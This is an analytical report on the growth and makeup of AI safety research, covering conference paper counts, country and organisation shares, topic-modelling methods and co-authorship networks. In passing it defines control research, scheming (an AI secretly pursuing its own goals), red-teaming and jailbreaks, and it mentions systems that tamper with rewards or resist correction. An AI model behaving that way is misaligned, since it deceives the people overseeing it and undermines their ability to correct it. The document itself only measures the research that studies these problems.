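ETO's 2 per cent is an average over six years, while the two conference figures are for the latest year only. Over the full period each covers, safety made up 3.1 per cent of papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus and 4.2 per cent of those at the three machine-learning conferences.

ETO's figure also stops at 2023, just before the steepest rise at the conferences. From 2020 to 2023, the ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied accepted 34,617 papers, of which 320 (0.9 per cent) were about safety. ETO's share for roughly the same years was about twice as high, as expected from its broader definition.

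The shares also have different denominators. ETO's includes AI research in every discipline, much of which would never go to a machine-learning conference. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, researchers published nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, roughly 10 per cent of all AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, so the Almanac's 56,000 safety articles would be about 2.8 per cent. This may be only a slight increase on the earlier 2 per cent, which could have been rounded down from almost 2.5.

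The same release counts about 130,000 articles on large language models and 23,000 on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles. By ETO's broad definition, safety has more than twice as many articles as autonomy but less than a third as many as AI in medicine.

### Growth in papers, in share and in the conferences

The number of safety papers at a conference can rise because the conference accepts more papers or because a larger share of them concern safety. The two effects multiply:

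growth in safety papers = growth in all accepted papers × growth in safety's share

| Series | Safety or ethics papers | All accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, ten conferences, 2020–2025 | × 37.7 | × 2.9 | × 13.0 |
| Ethics, ten conferences, 2020–2025 | × 3.8 | × 2.9 | × 1.3 |
| Safety, three conferences, 2019–2026 | × 111 | × 4.4 | × 25.0 |

The conferences in Silva and Oduro's corpus accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025. They would have accepted about 99 if safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2020 level, and about 440 if the share had risen but the conferences had not grown. Most of the increase therefore came from the rising share. AI ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 mostly because the conferences grew, since the share of ethics papers rose only from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent.

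The last row of the table compares three conferences in 2019 with two in 2026, so it understates the growth in papers. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers in 2026 as it did in 2025 (5,286), and 8.3 per cent of them concern safety, the 2026 total will rise by about 440.

Multiples this large also depend on very small starting numbers. If the language model missed nine safety papers from 2019, for instance, the true increase would be about 55-fold rather than 111-fold.

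A more serious example comes from Silva and Oduro, who report that the share of papers passing their permissive first screen was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share in every year. They conclude that the permissive screen did not create the trend, and this is convincing about the trend's direction. But a constant gap makes a much larger proportional difference in 2020, when the confirmed share was 0.5 per cent. On their figures, roughly 140 to 170 papers passed the first screen in 2020 and 1,600 to 1,700 in 2025, a tenfold to twelvefold increase, compared with 38-fold for confirmed papers. The share rose by about six percentage points in both series, so this measure depends less on where the boundary is drawn.

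The sources also differ on when the rise happened. ETO reports an especially big jump in 2023, while the conference counts jump in 2024, when safety's share rose from 1.5 per cent to 4.0 per cent at the ten conferences and 4.2 per cent at the three. ETO dates an article by the earliest year in its sources, so a paper posted as a preprint in 2023 and presented in 2024 counts for 2023, which may explain the difference.

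### Countries and organisations

The United States produces the most safety research in both ETO's data and the Scopus study, but the size of its lead differs between the two. An article with authors in several countries counts once for each country.

| Country | ETO articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | ETO share | Azmi and colleagues' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 37% |
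| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 8% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 19% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 5% |

Growth rates alone exaggerate India's importance because it started from very few articles. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, the figures imply that American authors published about 1,500 articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024. Chinese output rose from about 460 to 2,100 on the same assumption, and Indian output from about 65 to 1,000. By this rough estimate, China added more articles to its annual output than the United States did, and India added almost as many as the United States.

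Carnegie Mellon University leads the Almanac's list of organisations with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Google is the leading company with 363, ahead of Microsoft with 326. The work is widely spread, as the ten most productive organisations contributed to at most 8 per cent of the articles.

A narrower search produces a very different list. In Azmi and colleagues' data, the University of Louisville and Oxford tie for first place with 25 documents each. Roman Yampolskiy, a Louisville computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, has 25 publications in the set. One researcher who regularly uses the phrase "AI safety" can therefore put a university at the top of a small corpus.

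### Why ETO's American share fell

ETO's three releases give the United States 40, then 30, then 21 per cent of AI safety articles. It would be easy to conclude that American researchers had cut back, but the number of American articles hardly changed:

| Period | All articles | US share | US articles | China share | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 | 12% | 3,600 |
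| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 13,500 | 12% | 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

The totals are approximate, as are the national counts in the first two rows, which come from multiplying the total by the share.

Missing affiliations are one possible explanation for the falling share. When an article has no recorded affiliation, ETO keeps it in the total but may credit it to no country, which lowers every country's share. The ten leading countries in the Almanac account for at most 57 per cent of the articles. Japan, in tenth place, has 931, and it would take another 26 countries with that many to account for the rest, so many of the remaining articles probably have no recorded country. If nearly half of all articles had no recorded country, the United States would still have about 40 per cent of those with a known country.

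However, missing affiliations should have reduced the other shares too. China's share stayed at 12 per cent throughout, and Europe's fell only from 19 to 18 per cent between the first two releases. Missing affiliations could explain the whole American decline only if they were concentrated among American articles, or if growth elsewhere offset the loss there.

Faster growth in other countries must partly explain why the American lead has shrunk. Each new release drops an early year, when the United States had a larger lead, and adds a recent one. But this should not reduce the number of American articles. The latest release replaced 2018 with 2024, a year of higher American output, which should have raised the American count to between 14,000 and 15,000, but the count fell below 12,000.

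ETO's data had changed in the meantime. In October 2025, ETO introduced a new method for matching authors to organisations and countries. Its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* says the method added more than 3.5 million country affiliations across the whole corpus and that corrections had lowered some publication counts. ETO also removed Web of Science records, which cut its publications by about 7 per cent. It found that this loss was fairly even across regions, so it would explain only about a third of the American shortfall.

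Changes in the ranking of organisations suggest that the new matching method had a large effect. Google fell from first place in the second release to seventh in the third, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rose from outside the top ten to third place. The two releases share five of their six years, so changes in actual output could hardly explain such large moves.

The fall from 40 to 30 per cent came before the new method, so the method cannot explain it. Between those releases, the total rose by about 15,000 articles and the American count by only about 1,500. Growth in other countries and missing affiliations in the newest records both seem likely causes, and yearly counts of articles with no known country would help separate them. Without those counts, the three percentages are not reliable as a time series. They support the claim that research outside the United States has grown faster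 than American research, but not the claim that the American share has halved.

### Growth from outside the safety organisations

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had a link to an established safety organisation, training programme or funder, either through an author's affiliation or in the acknowledgements. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16 per cent. The full text of another 45 papers from 2026 was unavailable. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the share was also higher across 2019 to 2025, at about a third.

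Established organisations are publishing more papers each year, but researchers with no identified link to them account for about 800 of the 945 papers added to the annual total. The search missed around 10 per cent of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the established organisations' 2026 share only to about 17 per cent.

Among large AI companies, Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers from all years, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The order changes if each paper counts only for the organisation that led it. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, then comes first with 48, followed by the Canadian research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

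The organisations a funder knows best therefore now account for a small part of the published research. The influx has at least two possible explanations, with different implications. Mainstream researchers may have taken up safety problems because chatbots made those problems pressing and easy to study, or they may have begun to use the term "safety research" for work they would have done anyway.

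### What the counts leave out

Conference counts omit much safety research, even from universities. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. A new test for deceptive behaviour in language models could easily appear in one of those tracks.

Company research is also hard to count. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's Almanac, although Baidu, in tenth place, has only 76. Both companies publish much of their safety work as reports on their own websites, which the databases may not index. Juric and colleagues suspected that decisions not to publish had also lowered their counts of papers on reward hacking and interruptibility, the study of AI systems that people can safely stop.

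Research published only in Chinese is missing too. ETO used to cover Chinese journals better, but it and many other organisations outside China have lost access to those sources, so the count of 6,772 Chinese articles is better read as a minimum. ETO also warns that data for the most recent two years may be substantially incomplete, which would make the latest growth look smaller than it was.

Another way to find papers is to follow citations. Corm (2026), in *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, started with about 350 papers and collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it had confidently classified as being about safety. Corm's database now has close to 4,000 papers, including preprints that conference counts miss. It under-represents blog posts, and its contents depend on the initial papers.

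Omissions like these can distort trends as well as totals. Suppose researchers complete 1,000 pieces of safety work every year, but the share they publish at major conferences rises from 10 to 30 per cent because reviewers have become more receptive. The conference count would triple with no increase in research.

### How counts can rise without more knowledge

Relabelling is the simplest way for this to happen, since authors can give safety more prominence in an abstract without changing the experiments. In Silva and Oduro's two-stage results, as reconstructed above, about a quarter of the papers that passed the first screen in 2020 made safety an aim at least equal to their others, compared with about four-fifths in 2025. Silva and Oduro take this as a sign that safety research became more committed as it grew, but the pattern would be the same if authors had only learned to put safety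 first in their abstracts.

Relabelling reliability research as safety research probably cannot explain most of the rise, because the growth areas include jailbreaks and other problems of chatbots that hardly existed in 2020. One test for relabelling would be whether the reliability class shrank as the safety class grew. Another would be to compare the experiments in older reliability papers with those in recent safety papers.

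Researchers can also raise the count by splitting their results across more papers. A team that discovers a new attack on language models, builds a benchmark for it and tests a defence could publish one paper or three. None of the studies above measures how common this is, but academics have an incentive to do it because they need publications for jobs and promotions. Corm, a former quantitative trader new to the field, had the impression that most of the papers in the database were not substantive, and blamed this incentive.

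Language models have reduced the effort needed to write papers. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from shifts in word frequency that language models had modified up to 22 per cent of computer science papers by September 2024, compared with up to 9 per cent of mathematics papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers' output changed, using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They dated each author's adoption of language models from the first abstract with statistical signs of machine-written text, then compared adopters with similar authors whose abstracts showed no such signs.

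After researchers adopted AI writing tools, their output was 36 per cent higher on arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 per cent higher on the biology site bioRxiv, and 60 per cent higher on the social science site SSRN. The increases were largest for researchers likely to be writing in a second language. They ranged from 43 to 89 per cent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24 to 46 per cent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Some of the recent growth in Chinese and Indian safety research may therefore reflect easier writing in English, although most of the period ETO covers came before these tools were common.

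These are associations, and the method may exaggerate them. A researcher having a productive year submits more abstracts, any of which could trigger the detector, so high output may partly explain apparent adoption. The detector also misses authors who heavily edit AI-generated text. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI fields from this analysis to avoid confusing the effect with the boom in AI research, so applying their result to AI safety requires extrapolation.

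A rough calculation shows that language models could explain only a little of the growth up to 2024. If 22 per cent of papers came from authors whose output had risen by 36 per cent because of these models, the total would be only about 6 per cent higher than without them, whereas safety papers at the ten conferences increased 17-fold between 2020 and 2024. Language models also help authors in the rest of machine learning, so they would raise safety's share only if safety researchers used them more or benefited more from them.

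The effect of machine assistance on quality may matter more. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of abstracts by the length of their sentences and words, and checked whether each preprint later appeared in a peer-reviewed outlet. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of machine assistance, but a worse chance among assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024, one of the conferences used to count safety papers.

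Reviewers and funders can no longer rely on polished prose as a rough sign of careful research. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found that US federal grant abstracts with more signs of machine assistance had more complex writing. Language models also make it easier to relabel other work as safety research, because they can add a fluent sentence about catastrophic risk to any abstract.

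These measurements describe tools now more than two years old. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI systems that carry out research, reports that the share of mathematics preprints whose authors disclosed substantive AI use rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to 14 per cent in August. The review also cites a study of 41 million papers in which AI use was associated with more publications and citations, but also with narrower topics and less follow-up by other researchers. The long decline in single-author papers stopped or reversed around 2022 in 23 of 26 fields, most strongly where a model can take over the writing, coding and statistics. If one person can now do the work of a small team, the number of papers may rise much faster than the number of researchers, and the 6 per cent estimated for 2024 would be far too low for 2026.

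## What AI safety research is about

To see which problems AI safety researchers are working on, analysts sort papers by subject and track each subject's share from year to year. In the newest breakdowns of conference papers, the largest subject is interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The breakdowns differ on which subject was largest before 2023, probably because the analysts defined the subjects differently.

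### How software finds topics

The simplest method counts which terms appear in the same abstracts. Common terms often appear together by chance, so the software compares the observed number with the number expected if the terms were unrelated:

association = (n × n_ab) / (n_a × n_b)

Here n is the number of abstracts, n_a and n_b are the numbers that contain each term, and n_ab is the number that contain both. Suppose that 60 of 400 abstracts contain "adversarial", 50 contain "attack" and 30 contain both. Chance alone would give 7.5 abstracts with both, so the association is 30 / 7.5 = 4. The software links strongly associated terms and divides the network into groups. The analyst names the groups and decides how often a term must appear to be included. The method groups terms rather than papers, so it doesn't give the share of papers on each subject.

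Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) does give shares. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. The model assumes that documents arise as follows:

1. For each of K topics, draw a set of word probabilities, φ, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter β. A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of proportions that add up to 1.
2. For each document, draw a set of topic proportions, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α.
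3. For each word in the document, draw a topic according to θ, then draw a word according to that topic's φ.

The probability that a given word in document d is w is therefore a sum over the topics:

P(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d, k) × φ(k, w)

For example, suppose an abstract is 70 per cent about attacks and 30 per cent about training, and "prompt" makes up 4 per cent of the words in the attack topic and 1 per cent in the training topic. Each word in the abstract then has a 3.1 per cent chance of being "prompt" (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01).

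The software receives only the words and finds values of θ and φ that would make them likely. The analyst chooses K, α and β. A small α produces documents with few topics each, and a small β produces topics in which few words are common. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) used a related method, the structural topic model, to divide AI research into 150 topics, then grouped them as rising, stable or declining.

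No automatic method reliably chooses K, the number of topics. A common approach is to minimise perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts documents outside its training data. Another is to maximise coherence, which measures how often a topic's main words appear together. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (Smetana and Khazanovich, 2026) cites studies in which perplexity often contradicted human judgement and topics with high coherence scores were still hard to name.

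LDA also ignores word order and doesn't know that "jailbreak" and "prompt attack" have similar meanings. BERTopic, a newer method, starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. It usually compresses each embedding to a handful of numbers, then runs a clustering program called HDBSCAN to find dense groups of documents. HDBSCAN leaves documents outside every dense group as outliers. To describe a cluster, BERTopic gives each word a weight:

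weight = frequency in the cluster × log(1 + A / frequency in all clusters)

A is the average number of words per cluster. The formula gives more weight to words that are common in one cluster and rare elsewhere. The analyst has to set the minimum size of a cluster, but not the number of clusters. If the minimum is 50, a subject with 14 papers can't have its own cluster, and its papers become outliers or join a larger subject.

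Another approach is to write the categories in advance and have a language model assign each paper to one. Silva and Oduro did this with 19 safety categories adapted from published research agendas. Their model could record a second category for a paper, but their breakdown uses only the main one. Fixed categories are easy to interpret and to compare across years. However, a subject missing from the list will not show up in the results, because the model has to put papers about it in another category.

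Even when software sets the number of topics, the result depends on other settings that researchers choose. Smetana and Khazanovich repeatedly split 1,519 engineering articles into seven clusters and had a language model name the clusters and re-sort the articles. They kept a cluster only if the model put at least 60 per cent of its articles back into it, and stopped when fewer than 10 per cent of all articles were left. This produced 16 topics, but a different threshold could have produced more or fewer. Their manual check gave an accuracy of 76 per cent.

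The level of detail in the topics can matter more than the method. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which describes a system for tracking new papers, reports 6,673 detailed topics among 13,388 papers, but its monthly summaries merge them into 15 to 20. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analyzes 80,814 papers from five AI conferences. Of the papers from 2025, 1,296 had the topic "large language models", while 3,720 had a keyword containing "language model". Both counts are correct, but a reader who saw only one could misjudge the size of the subject by a factor of nearly three.

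### Two methods on the same papers

*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on research into the limitations of language models, a field that overlaps with safety research but also covers problems such as weak reasoning. The study used 14,648 papers from 2022 to early 2025 whose abstracts discussed limitations in some depth. Of these, 2,387 came mainly from language-processing conferences and 12,261 were arXiv preprints. The study sorted only the passages about limitations rather than the full abstracts.

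BERTopic assigned each paper at most one topic. The other method, LLooM, used a language model to propose topics from clusters of passages and then check every paper against every topic, so a paper could have several. Conference papers averaged 1.5 topics under LLooM, and preprints averaged 1.8.

Reasoning was the largest topic among the conference papers under both methods, but its share was 36.4 per cent under BERTopic and 26.3 per cent under LLooM. BERTopic produced only 7 topics for these papers, compared with LLooM's 13, and its reasoning topic also included work on combining text with images. Among the preprints, the largest topic was social bias under BERTopic (16.8 per cent) and trustworthiness under LLooM (21.0 per cent). Trustworthiness was not a separate topic under BERTopic.

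Even the 21 per cent figure for trustworthiness is ambiguous. Kostikova and colleagues describe it as a share of papers, but in their trend analysis that share stays between 40 and 45 per cent. The lower figure may be a share of all topic labels. Preprints have 1.8 labels on average, so 21 per cent of labels would be about 38 per cent of papers, much closer to the trend figures.

The methods also disagreed about which topics were growing:

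| Topic | Papers | BERTopic | LLooM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long inputs | Conferences | Flat | Rising |
| Long inputs | Preprints | Falling | Flat |
| Social bias | Preprints | Flat | Falling |
| Security risks | Preprints | Rising | Rising |
| Text combined with images | Preprints | Rising | Rising |

LLooM's results suggest that researchers were turning away from social bias, but BERTopic's results for the same preprints do not. Both sets of results suggest that security was growing as a topic, although the rise was statistically significant only in LLooM's.

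Bad clustering doesn't seem to explain the differences. Two experts re-sorted 110 of the papers, and their agreement with BERTopic's clusters was substantial for conference papers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74) and moderate for preprints (0.55 to 0.59). But agreement between the two methods' groupings was only about 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Different sensible ways of dividing a literature can give different trends. Kostikova and colleagues therefore relied mainly on results that appeared under both methods, such as the prominence of reasoning, hallucination and security.

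A topic's measured growth also depends on the denominator. The share of language-model papers on arXiv that discussed problems with alignment roughly doubled in 2023, partly because papers on limitations of every kind were becoming more common. Kostikova and colleagues also calculated alignment's share of the papers on limitations, to see whether it was gaining on other limitations. That share rose too, reaching about 18 per cent by 2025.

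### Maps from before the recent growth

Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, made an early map of the field a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Their sources included 707 manuscripts from arXiv, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers discuss their work, and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites. They converted titles and abstracts into embeddings and divided the research into five clusters. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes four of them:

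- Agent alignment covers systems that act in a real or simulated environment, usually after training by reinforcement learning.
- Foundational work develops theories of agency and decision-making.
- Tool alignment covers systems that do not act as agents, including the language models of the time.
- Value alignment studies how to learn human preferences and stop systems from acting against them.

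The fifth cluster was AI governance.

This map is now mainly of historical interest. Its tool-alignment cluster contained interpretability, the alignment of language models and scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. Most of today's conference papers on safety would probably fall into that cluster. The distinction between tools and agents has also weakened, because developers now build agents from language models.

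Kirchner and colleagues found that different subfields relied on different kinds of outlet, so an analyst who looked only at arXiv would have given some subfields too little weight.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked at mostly peer-reviewed research. In November 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus for AI papers containing words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. After reading the results, they kept 383 papers that had a clear safety motivation and were not specific to one narrow application.

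Their analysis of co-occurring terms used those that appeared at least ten times and passed a relevance threshold. It produced four groups:

- human and social concerns, such as trust and accountability
- safe reinforcement learning
- supervised learning, especially classifiers that tolerate noisy data
- adversarial attacks and defences

The group on human and social concerns was the largest, measured by the number of terms it contained rather than the number of papers. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risk each addressed, the largest category was noise and outliers in data. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which included systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and theoretical arguments about superintelligence.

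Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues older traditions of engineering safety and is not mainly about existential risk. Their data support this for the peer-reviewed literature up to 2023, but the search terms influenced the result. Papers on noisy data routinely use the word "robust", whereas a paper on deceptive AI may contain none of the three terms. The search also excluded online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appeared, and they acknowledge that this limits their findings.

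An older map, CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used clusters of papers linked by citations. It covered only robustness, interpretability and reward learning, so it could not show how large these areas were compared with the rest of the field.

### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers study AI systems once they are in everyday use. They collected papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, and sorted them into eight categories. Unlike the conference counts, their data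 include research that Anthropic and OpenAI published on their own websites.

The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities. Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for keywords about real-world use, such as medical and financial settings, misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations and copyright. These topics made up about 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. They counted fractions of papers, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

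These are shares of all generative AI research, not of safety research. Strauss and colleagues also report what percentage of the papers on each topic they classed as safety research. Together, the figures imply that about 110 of roughly 670 safety papers, or one in six, dealt with these topics, a much larger share than the headline suggests. The true number may be a little lower because some papers match more than one topic.

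The keywords probably also missed some relevant papers. The published list for medicine contains "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so an abstract that mentions only "patients" would not match. The copyright list contains phrases such as "copyright law" but not "copyright" alone, and the search found only five papers. But a paper that mentions a hospital may not study a system in use there.

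Silva and Oduro's data provide better evidence of the gap, because they used a language model to identify the type of evidence in each paper. Only 0.8 per cent of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8 per cent of ethics papers. Data from human participants appeared in 1.1 per cent of safety papers and 9.8 per cent of ethics papers. About 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, such as benchmark scores. An abstract may omit some of the evidence, but that problem affects ethics papers too.

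Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives and to a research tradition that treats the model itself as the source of danger. They also discuss access to data as a cause. Companies hold the records of how people use their systems and may study them without publishing the results, while outside researchers rarely see these records.

### The newest breakdowns

The two groups that counted safety papers at machine-learning conferences also sorted them by subject. Silva and Oduro sorted 2,182 papers from ten conferences. The other group sorted 2,328 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS into similar categories.

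Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, while adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause errors. Safeguards include filters that block harmful requests. Control researchers look for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its operators. A system is scheming when it secretly pursues its own goals.

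| Subject | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Agent foundations | 37 (1.7%) | 27 (1.2%) |
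| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 (1.3%) | 101 (4.3%) |
| Other | 172 (7.9%) | 139 (6.0%) |

In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72 per cent of safety papers. At the three conferences they account for 60 per cent, largely because red-teaming has a smaller share there and adversarial robustness a larger one. Together, red-teaming and adversarial robustness make up 25 per cent of the papers in each dataset. The two datasets therefore seem to contain a similar share of research on attacks and defences, but divide it differently between the two categories. A paper that develops an attack on a chatbot and then trains the chatbot to resist it could reasonably go in either.

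The choice of categories may also explain part of the difference in research on catastrophic risks. Silva and Oduro put 91 papers under evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, 13 under auditing and only 11 under dangerous-capability evaluations. The other classification has neither of the first two categories and has 55 papers under dangerous capabilities. Silva and Oduro might have counted some of those as harm evaluations or audits. The other classification also includes 2026, when these subjects may have been more common. In both datasets, fewer than one in twenty safety papers are about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

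The larger disagreement between studies is about how the field has changed. According to Silva and Oduro, interpretability and a small related category, monitoring, fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025, while work on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. But at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, interpretability became the largest subject in 2023, overtaking adversarial robustness, which had led since 2020.

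The early samples are small. Silva and Oduro's 55.9 per cent is 19 of 34 papers, so moving four papers to another category would change the share by 12 percentage points. They warn that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers. The other classification includes only 105 safety papers in total at its three conferences from 2020 to 2022.

When there are so few papers, the choice of which to include has a larger effect. Silva and Oduro assign robustness research on narrower systems to the reliability class. This rule would have removed many early papers on adversarial attacks, because much of that research used image classifiers before chatbots became common. The early ranking could reverse if the other classification accepted more work on image classifiers, or less of the general interpretability research that Silva and Oduro included.

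The choice of conferences may have contributed, because Silva and Oduro included three language-processing conferences, whose researchers were already studying the internal workings of language models in 2020. The available totals don't show how much each explanation matters. Comparing the labels of the early papers that appear in both datasets could show this, and there are few enough of these papers to read by hand.

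Both studies used DeepSeek models, so a difference between model families probably didn't cause the discrepancy. Silva and Oduro's second model, from another family, assigned 85 per cent of papers to the same broad subject group as the first (kappa 0.83). But red-teaming and adversarial robustness are in the same broad group, so this check didn't measure whether the models agreed on which papers belonged to each.

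### What a change in a topic's share can mean

A topic's share can fall while its number of papers grows, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have lost interest or give the topic lower priority. In Silva and Oduro's data, the share of agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose, fell from 17.6 per cent in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, and they describe it as having almost disappeared. But the number of agent foundations papers at these conferences went from 6 to about 8, while the rest of the field grew enormously. Interpretability also lost share while growing from 19 papers to about 417, including those on monitoring.

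A share can fall for several reasons, and each calls for a different check:

| Reason | What an analyst could check |
|---|---|
| Other subjects grew faster | Whether the number of papers also fell |
| Researchers solved the problem | Whether independent tests support the solution |
| Researchers abandoned it | Whether the main questions are still open and their authors have moved on |
| Researchers renamed it or merged it with another subject | Whether newer papers ask the same questions in different words |
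| Researchers publish it elsewhere | Whether the same authors post reports, preprints or forum articles |

Machine translation is a likely case of merging. Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers on neural machine translation at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, peaked at 64 in 2019 and were roughly flat from 2022 to 2025. ACL grew from 1,651 to 4,547 papers over those three years, so translation's share fell by almost two-thirds. Meanwhile, papers on "large language models" rose from 5 to 447. Researchers can now study translation as one of many tasks for a language model, and their papers may have different keywords. Testing this explanation would require reading the language-model papers and counting those that deal with translation.

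In safety research, work on making image classifiers robust could have merged into work on jailbreaks in the same way. Both concern inputs that make a model fail, but a text classifier trained on the older vocabulary might treat the newer papers as a different subject. Khanbayov and Kurban merged variants of the same name before counting, but this only helps when the analyst knows that the terms belong together.

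Counts of research on dangerous capabilities may be low because researchers publish such work elsewhere. Companies report many of their tests for these capabilities in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The conference counts don't cover system cards, and Strauss and colleagues deliberately excluded them. A company could have a large team testing whether its models help people make biological weapons without any of that work appearing in these breakdowns.

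A rising share is also hard to interpret. Red-teaming may have grown because researchers think jailbreaks are important, but it is also easy to study. Someone with access to a chatbot can try a new attack and measure its success within days, whereas a study of how a system affects hospital patients may take years and require the hospital's cooperation. The shares therefore partly reflect what researchers can study and publish quickly. Kostikova and colleagues likewise warn that their trends measure the attention a limitation receives, not its severity.

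Recent growth also does not reliably predict which topics will grow next. Khanbayov and Kurban designed four criteria to identify topics about to surge, set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, and tested the criteria on surges between 2023 and 2025. The criteria identified 63 per cent of the surges, but only 27 per cent of the topics they flagged went on to surge, twice the base rate of 13.5 per cent. The method could therefore help a funder decide which topics to watch, but it is not accurate enough to treat every flagged topic as the field's next direction.

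## Who works with whom and who is cited

Two groups of researchers can study the same subject for years without writing a paper together or citing each other's results. Co-authorship and citation networks can reveal this separation, which topic shares can't show.

### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

To measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, Roytburg and Miller built a co-authorship network using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept only the 4,564 of 20,690 authors who had at least two papers. They labeled authors the same way as papers, so an author was "mixed" if their papers together contained both safety and ethics terms.

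Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same group. It was 83.1 per cent, from which they concluded that over four in five collaborations were between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 per cent, were mixed, so the result depends heavily on how those authors were counted.

Roytburg and Miller don't explain this, but their other figures allow a check. They count only safety–safety and ethics–ethics links as in-group. They also report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links lead to other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links to other ethics authors. Let s and e be the shares of all links that fall within safety and within ethics, and x the share that runs between them:

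s / (s + x) = 0.735

e / (e + x) = 0.682

If there are no other links, the three shares add up to 1, which gives x = 0.169 and s + e = 0.831, exactly the published figure. Links to a separate mixed group would have lowered it, so the calculation must have used only two groups.

Leaving out the mixed authors would not produce the 83.1 per cent either, because homophily would then be 100 per cent. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never be linked, since a paper they wrote together would count towards both labels and make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have assigned each mixed author to one side, perhaps by whichever vocabulary was more common in their papers. If so, the 83.1 per cent describes researchers who lean towards safety or ethics, many of whom use the language of both. It doesn't follow that half of them work seriously in both fields,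 since a single matching term is enough to make an author mixed.

About 55 per cent of link ends belong to the safety side, so random mixing would put about 51 per cent of links within a group (0.55² + 0.45²). Subtracting this from the observed share gives the network's modularity, which measures how much more densely a network is linked within its groups than chance would produce:

modularity = 0.831 − 0.506 = 0.325

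Complete separation would give 0.494, so the network is about two-thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation.

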